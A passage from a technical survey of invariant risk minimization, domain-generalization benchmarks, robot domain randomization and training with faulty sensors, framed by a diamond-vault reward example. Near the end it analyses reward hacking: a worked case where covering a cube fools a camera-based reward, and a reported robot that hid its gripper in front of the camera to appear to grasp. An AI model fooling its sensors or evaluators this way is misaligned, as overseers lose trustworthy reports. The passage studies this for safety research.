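where ε > 1 sets the size of the regions treated as familiar. The penalty shrinks in proportion to *p*², apart from a factor that grows with *k* and the size of the means. For *k* = 100 and ε = 2, *p* is about four in a million. In a new environment far enough from all the training ones, the predictor matches ordinary training on almost every input. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, it is wrong on nearly all of them.

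The theorem proves that this predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. The theorem also depends on environments that barely overlap, so that a predictor can tell them apart from everything else. A small image classifier may never learn such a contrived rule, but the possibility is more worrying for a system that can already recognize situations unlike its training.

### A penalty that accepts the wrong predictor

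Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a failure that no number of similar environments can fix. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits. The label *Y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit *X*₁ differs from *Y* with probability α, and the colour *X*₂ differs from *Y* with probability β. Only β changes between environments. In the failing example, α is 0.1, and β is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other.

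Consider predictors that output *a* · *X*₁ when digit and colour agree, and *b* · *X*₁ when they disagree. A predictor that ignores colour has *a* = *b*. For squared error, IRM's practical penalty is zero in an environment when the average squared prediction equals the average of prediction times label:

(0.9 − 0.8β)*a*² + (0.1 + 0.8β)*b*² = (0.9 − β)*a* + (β − 0.1)*b*.

If this holds at two different values of β, the terms that contain β must cancel, which gives

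(*a* − *b*) · (1 − 0.8(*a* + *b*)) = 0.

If *a* = *b*, the rest of the equation makes both equal to either 0 or 0.8, and 0.8 gives the best predictor without colour. Otherwise *a* + *b* = 1.25, which gives *a* ≈ 0.956 and *b* ≈ 0.294, or the reverse. Both of these solutions use colour. Because β has dropped out, all four solutions satisfy the equation in every environment of this family, so training on more of these environments would not eliminate any of them.

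IRM's original definition does not have this problem. It lets the classifier *w* be any function. With that definition, two environments are enough to identify the invariant predictors, the two with *a* = *b*. The practical version only checks whether rescaling the predictions would help. Among the four solutions, it picks the one with the lowest training loss, which here uses colour.

| Predictor | *a* | *b* | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 (test) |
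|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Best invariant predictor | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM, penalty fully enforced | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Practical IRM relies more on colour than ordinary training does and has a higher test loss, measured as half the squared error. Strengthening the penalty increases both. All three predictors guess the same label on every input, so the harm in this example comes from misplaced confidence rather than additional wrong answers.

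Solving the same equations for other values of α shows that the two bad solutions exist only when α is below about 0.146. The original Colored MNIST has α = 0.25, so its labels are noisy enough to prevent this failure in IRM.

Kamath and colleagues then trained neural networks on images. With the original noise level, practical IRM had a much lower test loss than ordinary training. With α = 0.1, the two methods did about equally well, so the failure was milder than the two-bit calculation predicts.

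Even the original definition can lead to a poor choice when several invariant predictors exist. In another example from the same paper, one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and a second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, although its loss can approach 0.50 in other environments.

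### Difficulties in training

Even with a sound objective, training can fail to find the invariant predictor. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, ran gradient descent on a problem with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments. With the practical IRM penalty, the result depended heavily on the starting point, and most runs did not find the correct predictor.

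The penalty may also act too late. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) analyses a small model in which the weight on a feature is the product of two parameters. The ordinary loss contains a term proportional to this product, while the lowest-order term in the IRM penalty is proportional to its square. If both parameters begin at 0.1, the product is 0.01 and its square is 0.0001. The ordinary loss therefore determines which features the model starts to learn, unless the penalty weight λ is very large.

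Limited data makes a very large penalty weight λ risky. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the exact constraint selects a good predictor, then shifted the environments' probabilities by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error. Only the predictor that always outputs 0 still satisfied the constraint. The penalty must be strong enough to enforce invariance but weak enough to tolerate such errors.

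### Repaired objectives and what they need

Several groups have proposed replacements for the IRM penalty. Most require *environment labels*, which record the environment each example came from, and all rely on further assumptions.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) addressed the optimization problem with the same kind of game between environments that Sonar and colleagues used for policies. The players in this game are classifiers, and its equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, even when the classifiers are nonlinear. In experiments, the method was about as accurate as IRM or more accurate, and its accuracy varied much less. It still needs training environments diverse enough for invariance across them to carry over to new ones.

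*Risk extrapolation*, or REx, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalizes differences in risk between environments. With a strong enough penalty, it solves the two-bit example by selecting the best invariant predictor, which has a loss of 0.18 in every environment. But in the storeroom, predicting from deliveries has an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while reading the scale has an error of 1 in both, so REx would choose the scale. REx needs the unavoidable uncertainty about the outcome to be the same in every environment.

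REx can also reduce differences in risk between environments by raising the lower risk. Suppose the risk is 0.1 in an environment with reliable labels and 0.5 in one with noisy labels, and the objective is the mean risk plus ten times the variance. Raising the first risk to 0.3 lowers the objective from 0.7 to 0.5, although the model does no better in either environment. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) formally analyzes this failure. Its remedy is to treat the risk in the reliable environment as a fixed reference, so that the penalty only pulls the other risk towards it. This requires the designers to know which environment is reliable.

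Huh and Baidya traced the fault in practical IRM to its constraint, which requires the average of prediction times label to equal the average squared prediction within each environment. The average squared prediction can differ between environments, so the constraint does not guarantee that any quantity is the same in all of them. Their reciprocal objective, MRI, instead requires the average prediction for each label to be the same in every environment. Its practical version requires the average of prediction times label to be the same. In the two-bit example, that average is (0.9 − β)*a* + (β − 0.1)*b*, which is independent of β only if *a* = *b*.

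For linear predictors, the MRI constraint is linear, so there is a single best solution, and gradient descent found it from every starting point in Huh and Baidya's small example. They also report near-optimal results on image problems, including variants of Colored MNIST. The linear guarantee still requires more environments than spurious features. MRI also assumes that the label has the same distribution everywhere. The storeroom breaks this assumption because the variance of the gold doubles between environments. The practical constraint then allows only predictions that are uncorrelated with the gold, and the best of these is to predict the average every time.

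The simplest repair, which needs no penalty, is to retrain the predictor, or just its last layer, on a small balanced dataset in which the suspect feature is unrelated to the label. In the two-bit example, this means data with β = 0.5. Colour then carries no information, and ordinary least squares gives *a* = *b* = 0.8. This method doesn't require environment labels, but someone has to know which feature is spurious and its value in each example. In the vault, the designers would need nights on which they knew both whether the diamond was there and whether the camera was working, and retraining would not address faults that nobody had thought of.

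The two toy problems favour different methods. The table gives the result of each with unlimited data and strict enforcement.

| Method | Storeroom | Two-bit example (α = 0.1) | What the designers must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical IRM | Uses deliveries (correct) | Uses colour | Environment labels |
| REx | Reads the scale | Ignores colour (correct) | Environment labels; equal noise in the outcome everywhere |
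| Practical MRI | Always predicts the average | Ignores colour (correct) | Environment labels; same distribution of outcomes everywhere |
| Retraining on balanced data | Uses deliveries (correct) | Ignores colour (correct) | The spurious feature and its value in each example |

### DomainBed

In *domain generalization*, researchers train predictors on several environments and test them on a new one. By 2020 they had dozens of methods but had tested them under different conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced a common test, DomainBed, with seven image datasets and nine methods, including IRM and ordinary training. They held out each environment in turn, tried 20 random settings per method, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks. They also compared three ways of choosing among the settings.

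| Data used to choose the settings | Colored MNIST: ordinary training | Colored MNIST: IRM | All seven datasets: ordinary training | All seven datasets: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

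No specialized method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. On Colored MNIST, averaged over all choices of test environment, IRM had a clear advantage only when the researchers chose its settings with data from the test environment, which designers would not normally have. Arjovsky and colleagues had also looked at test performance when they chose IRM's settings. Choosing settings without test data is a problem for invariance methods in general, because a predictor that ignores a useful but unreliable sensor scores worse on data from the training environments.

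Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that ordinary training did so well because they used a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, such as random crops and colour changes. Augmentation can remove spurious features if it happens to vary them. The researchers did not claim that the specialized methods could never do better.

### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Invariance penalties still do not reliably beat ordinary training on these image benchmarks. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists average accuracies on four DomainBed datasets. With a ResNet-50, ordinary training reached 59.8%, IRM 52.2% and the best listed alternative 61.9%. Ordinary training also reached 61.9% with a small vision transformer. In the 2020 results, IRM was less than two points behind ordinary training on the same four datasets, so the size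 of its deficit depends on implementation and tuning.

New methods often do better in the papers that introduce them. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports gains over ordinary training on all five real-image datasets, but with settings chosen on data from the test environment. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a new method improved average accuracy by 2 to 4 points on three datasets. The difference disappeared in a further test on photographs, with the whole pretrained network fine-tuned, because that network already handled photographs so well. The new method reached 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

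Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied this effect with CLIP, a type of model pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. They tested CORAL, which matches the covariance of features across environments, but not IRM. Across five datasets, CORAL reached 65.0% accuracy and ordinary fine-tuning 65.5%, while the pretrained model reached 71.5% without fine-tuning. The best method, which keeps the model close to its pretrained state, reached 78.1%. On images that pretraining had matched poorly to their labels, that method reached only 57.1%, compared with 47.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 75.8% for a model also trained on the test environment. Averaging a model's weights over the course of training also helped on these images. Good pretraining therefore accounts for much of the recent progress, and the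 methods remain weak where pretraining is poor.

These benchmarks may also be the wrong test for invariance. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of them lack the harmful changes in spurious correlations they are supposed to test. Models that are more accurate in familiar environments are usually more accurate in the new ones too, which should not happen if the benchmarks penalized reliance on spurious features. Averages can hide such failures, however. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found subsets of the test data, sometimes more than half of it, on which models that were more accurate in familiar environments did worse. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that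 the DomainBed datasets have too few environments for a meaningful comparison of performance in the worst ones. A tie on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about how the tied methods would compare on a vault whose camera can fail completely.

Evidence from systems with several sensors is mixed. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared ordinary training with eight specialized methods on 95 tasks that combined inputs such as video, sound and vibration. They call the overall gains marginal, and in sentiment analysis the best method beat ordinary training by only one point, 66.6% to 65.6%. In diagnosing motor faults, however, the best method reached 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%. A model trained directly on the test conditions reached 99.9%, so most of the gap remained. All the methods lost substantial accuracy when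 inputs were corrupted or missing.

Some evidence suggests that variety itself helps large vision-language models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two such models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on examples of different spurious correlations. As the number of kinds of correlation in training increased, accuracy improved on kinds the models had not seen. Accuracy on ordinary images fell, possibly because the models had been relying on shortcuts that usually work.

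## Randomizing what a robot sees in simulation

Image benchmarks such as those in DomainBed have only a few environments each, and people had to collect and label the pictures. A physics simulator used to train robots can produce a new environment for every training example. It also stores the true position of every object, so it can supply ground-truth labels and rewards.

Real friction, colours and delays differ from simulated ones, so a system that relies on details of the simulation fails on the real robot. This difference is called the *reality gap*. One response is to make the simulator more accurate. Domain randomization instead makes the simulator more varied, in the hope that the system will handle the real world as one more variation.

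### Finding an object on a table

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. Sadeghi and Levine had already used varied simulated scenes to train a policy that flew a real quadrotor, but mostly with realistic textures and on a task that needed little precision. Tobin and colleagues made no attempt at realism. For every training image, the simulator drew at random

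- up to ten other objects to ignore, and the positions of everything on the table;
- a plain colour, a gradient or a checker pattern for each surface, including the robot's;
- the number, position and character of the lights;
- the camera's position within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, with small changes to its angle and field of view;
- the type and amount of noise in the image.

The label was the object's true position in the simulator, and training reduced the squared distance between that position and the network's estimate. The simulator drew the target's colour independently of everything else, so colour carried no information about which object was the target, and with ordinary training the network learned to use shape and size, which were informative. As with retraining on balanced data, the designers have to think of each misleading feature beforehand.

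On 480 real webcam images, the detectors' average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A real robot used two of the best detectors and standard motion-planning software to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes.

The researchers also removed parts of the randomization. Removing other objects from the training images barely changed the error on an uncluttered table but raised it from 1.8 to 7.2 cm on a cluttered one. Using a fixed camera in training raised the error for a single object from 1.3 to 2.0 cm. Image noise made almost no difference. Accuracy dropped considerably when training used fewer than 1,000 texture combinations. The robustness was thus fairly specific to what the simulator had varied.

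### Training a policy for a robot hand

Unlike a detector, which only locates objects, a policy has to act. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a system from the AI company OpenAI that manipulates the cube with a single five-fingered hand. An ordinary solver program works out the moves, and the policy controls the fingers. Each of the policy's goals is either to turn the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the whole cube so that another face is on top.

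Training repeats the following steps in simulation:

1. The simulator draws an environment at random. It varies the cube's size and mass, friction, gravity, the delay before a command takes effect, the slack in the motors and the amount of noise in the readings, among other things.
2. The policy receives noisy readings of the fingertips' positions, the cube's position and orientation, and how far the cube is from the goal. Part of the noise stays constant throughout an attempt, much like the error of a badly calibrated sensor, and part changes at every step.
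3. The policy chooses a movement for each of 20 joints, and the simulator works out what happens.
4. The simulator calculates the reward from the true state. The policy earns reward for getting closer to the goal, 5 more for reaching it and −20 for dropping the cube.
5. PPO adjusts the policy. It uses a second network, the *value network*, which predicts future reward and receives the exact state as well as the noisy readings. The robot doesn't need this network after training, so it can rely on information that only a simulator has.

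In simulation, the policy receives noisy readings of the cube's state from the simulator rather than images. On the real robot, a separate vision model replaces those readings with estimates of the cube's position, orientation and face angles from three cameras, and a motion-capture system tracks the fingertips. The researchers trained the vision model, like the policy, only on simulated data. They used supervised learning on images with random lights, camera positions, materials and colours, again with labels from the simulator's true state.

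Randomization was essential for the vision model. Without it, the average error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With it, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images. Testing only on simulated images would have made the model without randomization look better.

### Widening the ranges automatically

Someone has to choose the range over which each property varies. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy may fail on the real robot, and if they are very wide from the start, it may learn slowly or not at all. *Automatic domain randomization*, or ADR, adjusts the ranges during training. Each property *i* has a parameter λᵢ, which the simulator draws uniformly between a lower limit φᵢᴸ and an upper limit φᵢᴴ. For the hand, both limits start at the value that best matches the real robot, so at first there is only one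 environment.

About half the time, the simulator draws all the parameters from their current ranges and the policy trains as usual. The rest of the time, the algorithm tests a limit:

1. It picks one parameter at random, sets it to its lower or upper limit, and draws the others as usual.
2. It runs the policy and records how many goals the policy reaches.
3. Once it has 240 results for that limit, it takes their average. If the average is at least 20 goals, it moves the limit outwards by 0.02. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the limit inwards by 0.02. Otherwise the limit stays where it is.

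For example, the simulator multiplies the cube's standard width of 5.7 cm by exp(0.15λ). By the end of training, λ ranged from −1 to 1, giving widths from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. With these settings, each limit had to move outwards at least 50 times to reach that range, which takes at least 12,000 test runs per limit.

Akkaya and colleagues measure the breadth of the *d* ranges by the average logarithm of their widths:

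*H* = (1/*d*) Σᵢ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ).

*H* is 0 if every range has width 1, and exp(*H*) gives a typical width.

ADR can vary only what the simulator represents. To imitate other effects, the researchers added neural networks with random weights that disturbed the hand's movements and pushed the cube. These random networks worked better than networks trained to make the policy fail, at least in tests in other simulations. The researchers suggest the random networks helped more because they were more diverse.

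### Results on the real hand

The fairest comparison uses a simpler task, turning a plain block to a series of target orientations. Two policies trained for about two weeks with identical settings apart from the ranges. In simulation, the policy with manually set ranges reached an average of 42.5 targets before dropping the block, getting stuck or reaching the maximum of 50, and the policy with ADR reached 40.5. On the real hand, the averages over ten trials were 2.7 with manual ranges and 13.3 with ADR. Since the policies did about equally well in simulation, the difference on the real hand came from how well they transferred.

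The researchers tested the hand on a fixed scramble of the Rubik's cube with 26 face turns and 17 flips, which is as hard as solving the cube. Each row of the table covers ten trials. "Half" means the hand completed at least 22 of the 43 goals, and "full" means it completed all of them.

| Policy | Typical width of ranges, exp(*H*) | Source of face angles | Average goals reached | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
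| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | at most 0.57 | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | 0.92 | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months of training (XL) | 1.60 | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months of training (XXL) | 1.61 | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same XXL policy | 1.61 | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy completed the scramble in two of ten trials and stopped one goal short in another. The policies with the broadest ranges also trained for much longer and at a larger scale, so the table doesn't separate the effect of breadth from that of extra training. When the vision model estimated the face angles too, the best policy achieved less than half as much, so better sensing still mattered a great deal despite the randomization.

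### What the policy keeps in memory

The hand's policy is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Its weights stay fixed after training, but its memory keeps changing, so the policy could use that memory to identify the kind of cube and hand. Akkaya and colleagues tested this by disturbing the policy and by reading its memory.

In each of 10,000 simulated trials, the policy had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at roughly 4 seconds, and the policy dropped the cube most often early on. The researchers averaged times only over trials in which the policy completed all 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in the hardest environments would have ended early, and later flips would have looked faster even if the policy had not sped up.

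They then interrupted the trials after the tenth and thirtieth flips in one of three ways:

- When they erased the memory, flips became slower for a while, although nothing in the environment had changed.
- When they redrew the physical properties, flips also became slower, and the policy failed more often than after losing its memory. It was probably still acting on what it had learned about the old conditions.
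- When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually became rarer. The policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the start.

For the second test, the researchers trained small networks, called *probes*, to predict properties of the environment from the memory alone. One probe predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. It did no better than chance at the start of a trial, but within seconds it was right more than 80% of the time. Probes for the cube's mass reached only 50 to 60%, perhaps because mass matters less for turning a face. Another probe sorted the cube's size into eight equal ranges. Its uncertainty fell from 3 bits, which is pure guessing, to about 2 bits and then levelled off, which is equivalent to narrowing the size down to four of the eight ranges. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the policy stores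 only as much as it needs to act well.

In the block task, the probe predicted the block's size more accurately from the memory of policies trained on broader ranges. Its accuracy after 4.8 seconds rose from 68% for the narrowest ranges to 83% for the broadest, though the policies trained on the broadest ranges had also trained longer.

A successful probe shows that the memory contains some information, but not that the policy uses it. Erasing the memory shows that the policy uses something in it, though this could include information about the movement in progress as well as the cube's properties. Together, the tests are good evidence that the policy infers physical conditions and adapts to them. They provide less evidence that it does the same for its sensors, because the probes covered the cube's size and mass, gravity and the length of a time step, but not the constant error in the policy's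 readings. The policy may well estimate that error too.

### Inferring the ground from the gait

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate network for this kind of inference. Its method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, controls a four-legged robot without a camera. In the first phase of training, the simulator gives the policy a summary of 17 properties of the environment, including the load on the robot's back, the strength of each motor and the friction of the ground. An encoder, trained together with the policy, learns to compress these properties into eight numbers that are useful for walking.

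The real robot has no access to these properties, so the second phase trains an *adaptation module* to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movements and commands. A leg on ice or under a heavy load doesn't move quite as the policy commanded, and the difference gives evidence of the cause. The simulator supplies the correct eight numbers as labels.

The researchers tested several methods in simulated conditions that changed during a run and went slightly beyond the training ranges. A policy trained with plain domain randomization succeeded in 62.4% of runs, and one with the adaptation module succeeded in 73.5%. A policy that received the true eight numbers succeeded in 76.2%, so the module recovered most of the possible benefit. A module that estimated all 17 properties directly did worse than plain randomization, at 56.5%. Different properties can have the same effect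 on the robot's movement, and walking doesn't require telling them apart.

To test the real robot, the researchers wrapped its feet in plastic and had it cross a plastic sheet covered in oil. It crossed in 90% of runs. In one run they analysed, two of the eight estimated numbers shifted when the robot began to slip and stayed at their new values after it regained a steady gait, as they should if they represent a slippery surface and not just the stumble.

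A similar idea works for quadrotors. *RAPTOR* (2025) describes a single policy that adapts to an unfamiliar quadrotor during flight. The researchers tested it on nine real quadrotors that it had not encountered in training, although their properties lay within the training ranges.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent systems carry out longer tasks, and many divide the training between a teacher and a student. In *VIRAL*, Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to walk between two tables, put down one object, pick up another and turn around. The teacher learned by reinforcement learning with access to the full state of the simulator. The student received only the inputs the real robot would have, which were camera images and readings from its own body, and learned to copy the teacher's actions. During the student's training, the simulator varied the lighting, materials,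 camera position, image quality and camera delay.

The student completed 54 of 59 consecutive cycles on the real robot with no training on real data. A person with over 1,000 hours of practice controlling this type of robot remotely completed every cycle but took slightly longer, at 21.4 seconds per cycle compared with the student's 20.2. A person with about an hour of practice succeeded 73% of the time.

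*FetchMan* (2026) used more than 150,000 simulated scenes to train a humanoid robot to walk up to an object and grasp it. The policy first learned to imitate simulated examples, then improved through reinforcement learning with a single reward for success. It succeeded 73.3% of the time in real scenes it had never encountered.

Other studies measured the effect of this randomization. In *VLK* (2026), a humanoid had to walk through a simulated lab under changing light and camera positions. It succeeded 41% of the time without visual randomization in training, 48% with random camera positions, 87% with random lighting and 90% with both. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that randomizing the background, lighting, clutter, table height and camera position together worked best on real robots. Changing them at every frame worked better than once per attempt.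 Automatic widening is also still in use. In *ADEPT* (2026), the ranges of physical properties such as mass expand as the policy's success rate rises.

Varied training does not always close the gap between simulation and reality. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) reports that performance at reorienting a cube dropped sharply from simulation to a real hand, despite randomization and careful measurement of the hardware. A policy trained on several types of hand also did worse on the real hand than one trained only on that hand's type. The researchers think training on several types kept the policy from exploiting each hand's particular strengths.

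Methods that don't use a randomized simulator can also work. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FINGR*, trained a policy on 435 successful turns of a cube's layers that people performed by controlling a real robot hand. The policy completed 99% of 300 test turns, and the full system solved ten out of ten scrambled cubes. This is a much better record than the 2019 hand's, but the task was easier because the cube was the smaller 2 × 2 × 2 version with markers for tracking, and the robot could put it down on a table to change its grip.

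### Where the reward comes from

In all the systems above whose reward is described in detail, the simulator calculates the reward from the true state. The policy for the Rubik's cube hand receives noisy observations, but its reward depends on where the cube really is. Kumar and colleagues reward the walking robot for its true forward speed, which isn't among the policy's inputs, and penalize wasted effort and slipping feet. The humanoid student in *VIRAL* receives no reward, but it copies a teacher whose reward came from the true positions of the robot and the objects. In the vault example, this would mean randomizing what the AI observes while still basing its reward on the diamond itself.

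The difference is easy to write down. Let *s*ₜ be the true state at step *t*, *R* the reward function and γ < 1 a discount on later rewards. Training looks for the policy that maximizes the average, over all the random environments, of

Σₜ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ),

while the policy can base its actions only on its observations. The best way to score well is to use those observations, however distorted, to infer whatever in the true state matters for the reward. A misleading image earns nothing. Now suppose that the designers had no access to the true state and calculated the reward from a camera-based estimate *ŝ*ₜ. Training would then maximize

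Σₜ γᵗ *R*(*ŝ*ₜ).

As long as the estimates are accurate, the two sums are the same. They come apart if the robot can influence the error.

Suppose that turning a face properly works 80% of the time, while covering part of the cube with a finger makes the camera system report a completed turn 90% of the time. With a reward of 5 for a completed turn, trying to turn the face properly earns 4 on average under either formula, assuming the cameras judge it correctly. Covering the cube earns 0 under the first formula and an average of 4.5 under the second, so the second rewards covering the cube more than turning it properly. Randomizing the images the policy receives would not change these averages.

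The 2019 hand faced no choice like this in training. The policy's readings were the true values plus random noise, and nothing the fingers did could usefully change that noise. The policy encountered the vision model's mistakes only after training, on the real robot. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a policy can learn to estimate the state of the world through changing and inaccurate sensors when its reward depends on that state, but they don't show what the policy would pursue if its reward came through the same sensors.

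Even with a correct reward, domain randomization can leave a proxy goal in place if that goal and the intended one lead to the same behavior in every random environment. Most of these studies varied sensors that still worked, and a camera that fails completely is a harder case.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents, including a simulated robot, without access to the true reward function. People watched pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. A model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward, so the robot's reward depended on what people saw through a camera.

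The method worked well on many tasks, including Atari games and simulated walking. But OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object and instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people comparing the clips could not judge depth well enough to notice. The simulator had the object's true position, but the reward did not depend on it.

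This is a single example, with no figures for how often it happened, and a reward learned from human judgments differs from a simulator's reward in other ways. Still, the cause is fairly clear, because the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. The lines improved the measurement the reward depended on, whereas randomizing only the robot's observations would have left people judging the same misleading clips.

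## Training with noisy and faulty sensors

Most of the simulated robots above had sensors that never stopped working, but real cameras freeze, scales jam and cables come loose. Such a fault only deprives the system of information if it affects the system's observations, but it changes what training reinforces if it affects the reward. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two kinds of change from a third, in how the environment itself behaves.

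### Switching sensors off

A policy with several sensors can come to need all of them at once, even when any one would be enough. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, tackled this with *sensor dropout*. Their policy drove a simulated racing car using a camera, a laser scanner and a set of physical readings such as speed and position. During training, the method

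1. draws one of the seven possible combinations of working sensors at random, never switching off all three;
2. sets the features from the missing sensors to zero;
3. scales up the remaining features to keep the total input to the next layer at a similar level.

The camera supplied 87.9% of the features, so when it was off, the method multiplied the remaining features by about 8. Ordinary dropout switches off individual neurons rather than whole sensors, so the network almost never trains without any input from the camera.

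When the researchers added mild noise to the sensors, the score of the policy trained with sensor dropout fell by 9.8%. A baseline's score fell by 51.7%, but that baseline was a set of single-sensor policies with a controller choosing among them, so it differed in more than dropout. The researchers made a closer comparison by blocking whole sensors and testing a similar network trained without sensor dropout. That network did much worse once it lost the camera, while the policy trained with dropout could still drive on the physical readings alone. However, the policy trained with dropout had a slightly lower final score in training.

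These tests rescaled the remaining features on the assumption that the system had already detected the fault, but a camera that keeps sending an old picture gives no sign that it is faulty.

Researchers have also used sensor dropout to train robots that learn by imitation. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, tested a real two-armed robot on six tasks. The ordinary policy succeeded in 14 of 30 trials with working vision, but in only 2 of 30 when each new batch of planned movements had a 10% chance of being computed without vision. Their method estimates which sense the policy relies on most and drops it during training. The resulting policy succeeded in 15 of 30 trials with the same vision loss. Policies trained by dropping a sense at random, without the method's extra term that discourages reliance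 on one sense, failed on many tasks even when vision worked.

The choice of which sensor to drop in training also mattered in *La-JEPA* (2026). A policy trained with dropout of the wrist camera alone succeeded 11.4% of the time from changed camera viewpoints and 42.0% with sensor noise. With dropout of either camera, the figures were 43.8% and 67.1%.

### Simulating particular faults

Broken sensors often stay broken for a while. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019), each simulated traffic sensor switched at random between working and failing. In one scenario, a working sensor had a 0.1% chance of failing at each step and a failed one had a 0.5% chance of recovering, so failures lasted 200 steps on average and each sensor was down a sixth of the time. Controllers whose networks used no dropout did substantially worse under sensor failures.

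A failing sensor may also keep reporting plausible numbers. *From Faults to Features* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2025) lists seven types of fault. The examples in the table are for a scale holding 50 kg.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Bias | Always reads 3 kg too high |
| Drift | The error grows by 1 kg a day |
| Hard fault | Reads 40 kg whatever is on it |
| Noise | Readings scatter widely around 50 kg |
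| Outliers | Occasionally reads 90 kg |
| Trimming | Never reads above 45 kg |
| Scaling | Reads 100 kg, twice the true weight |

The researchers trained a network to undo such faults. The data were one-second windows of 11 signals from a racing car, including its steering angle, brake force and accelerations. They corrupted about a tenth of the values, typically one signal for the full second. They replaced the signal with its average in a third of the examples, shifted it by up to three standard deviations in another third, and added noise as large as the signal's variation in the last third. The network had to reconstruct the original values from the rest of the data. The researchers then froze this network and trained a small additional one to estimate the car's sideways speed from the frozen network's features.

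They compared this with a network that had no pretraining and one pretrained only on signals replaced by their average, which is close to the usual practice. The network pretrained only on averaged signals coped best when a signal was replaced by its average, but on a new track it handled biased sensors worse than the network without pretraining. The network trained on all three faults had the smallest errors with biased sensors, and its training also helped when a signal doubled, a fault not in the training data. When there were no faults, its estimates on the familiar track were better than those of the network without pretraining, and on the new track they were about as good.

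The final test used a modified Lexus LC 500 that drove itself around a test track. A network estimated the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel, and the controller used that estimate to steer while the researchers corrupted one wheel-speed sensor. With a network trained without faults, the safety driver had to take over within seconds on the first attempt, and the car left the virtual track on the second. With a network trained on faults, the car stayed on course. But corrupting the forward-speed sensor made the car unstable even with the network trained on faults.

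The car test included only a handful of runs, and the baseline had never encountered a fault, so the results support training with faults in general more than this particular method. The method also depends on trusted data, since the researchers could give the network the correct values because they had damaged good recordings themselves.

### Worst-case observations

Faults chosen at random may not include the most damaging ones. An adversary can choose the faults instead, as in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). When the true state is *s*, the adversary shows the policy a different state ν(*s*) from a permitted set *B*(*s*). The policy acts on ν(*s*), but the environment continues from *s*.

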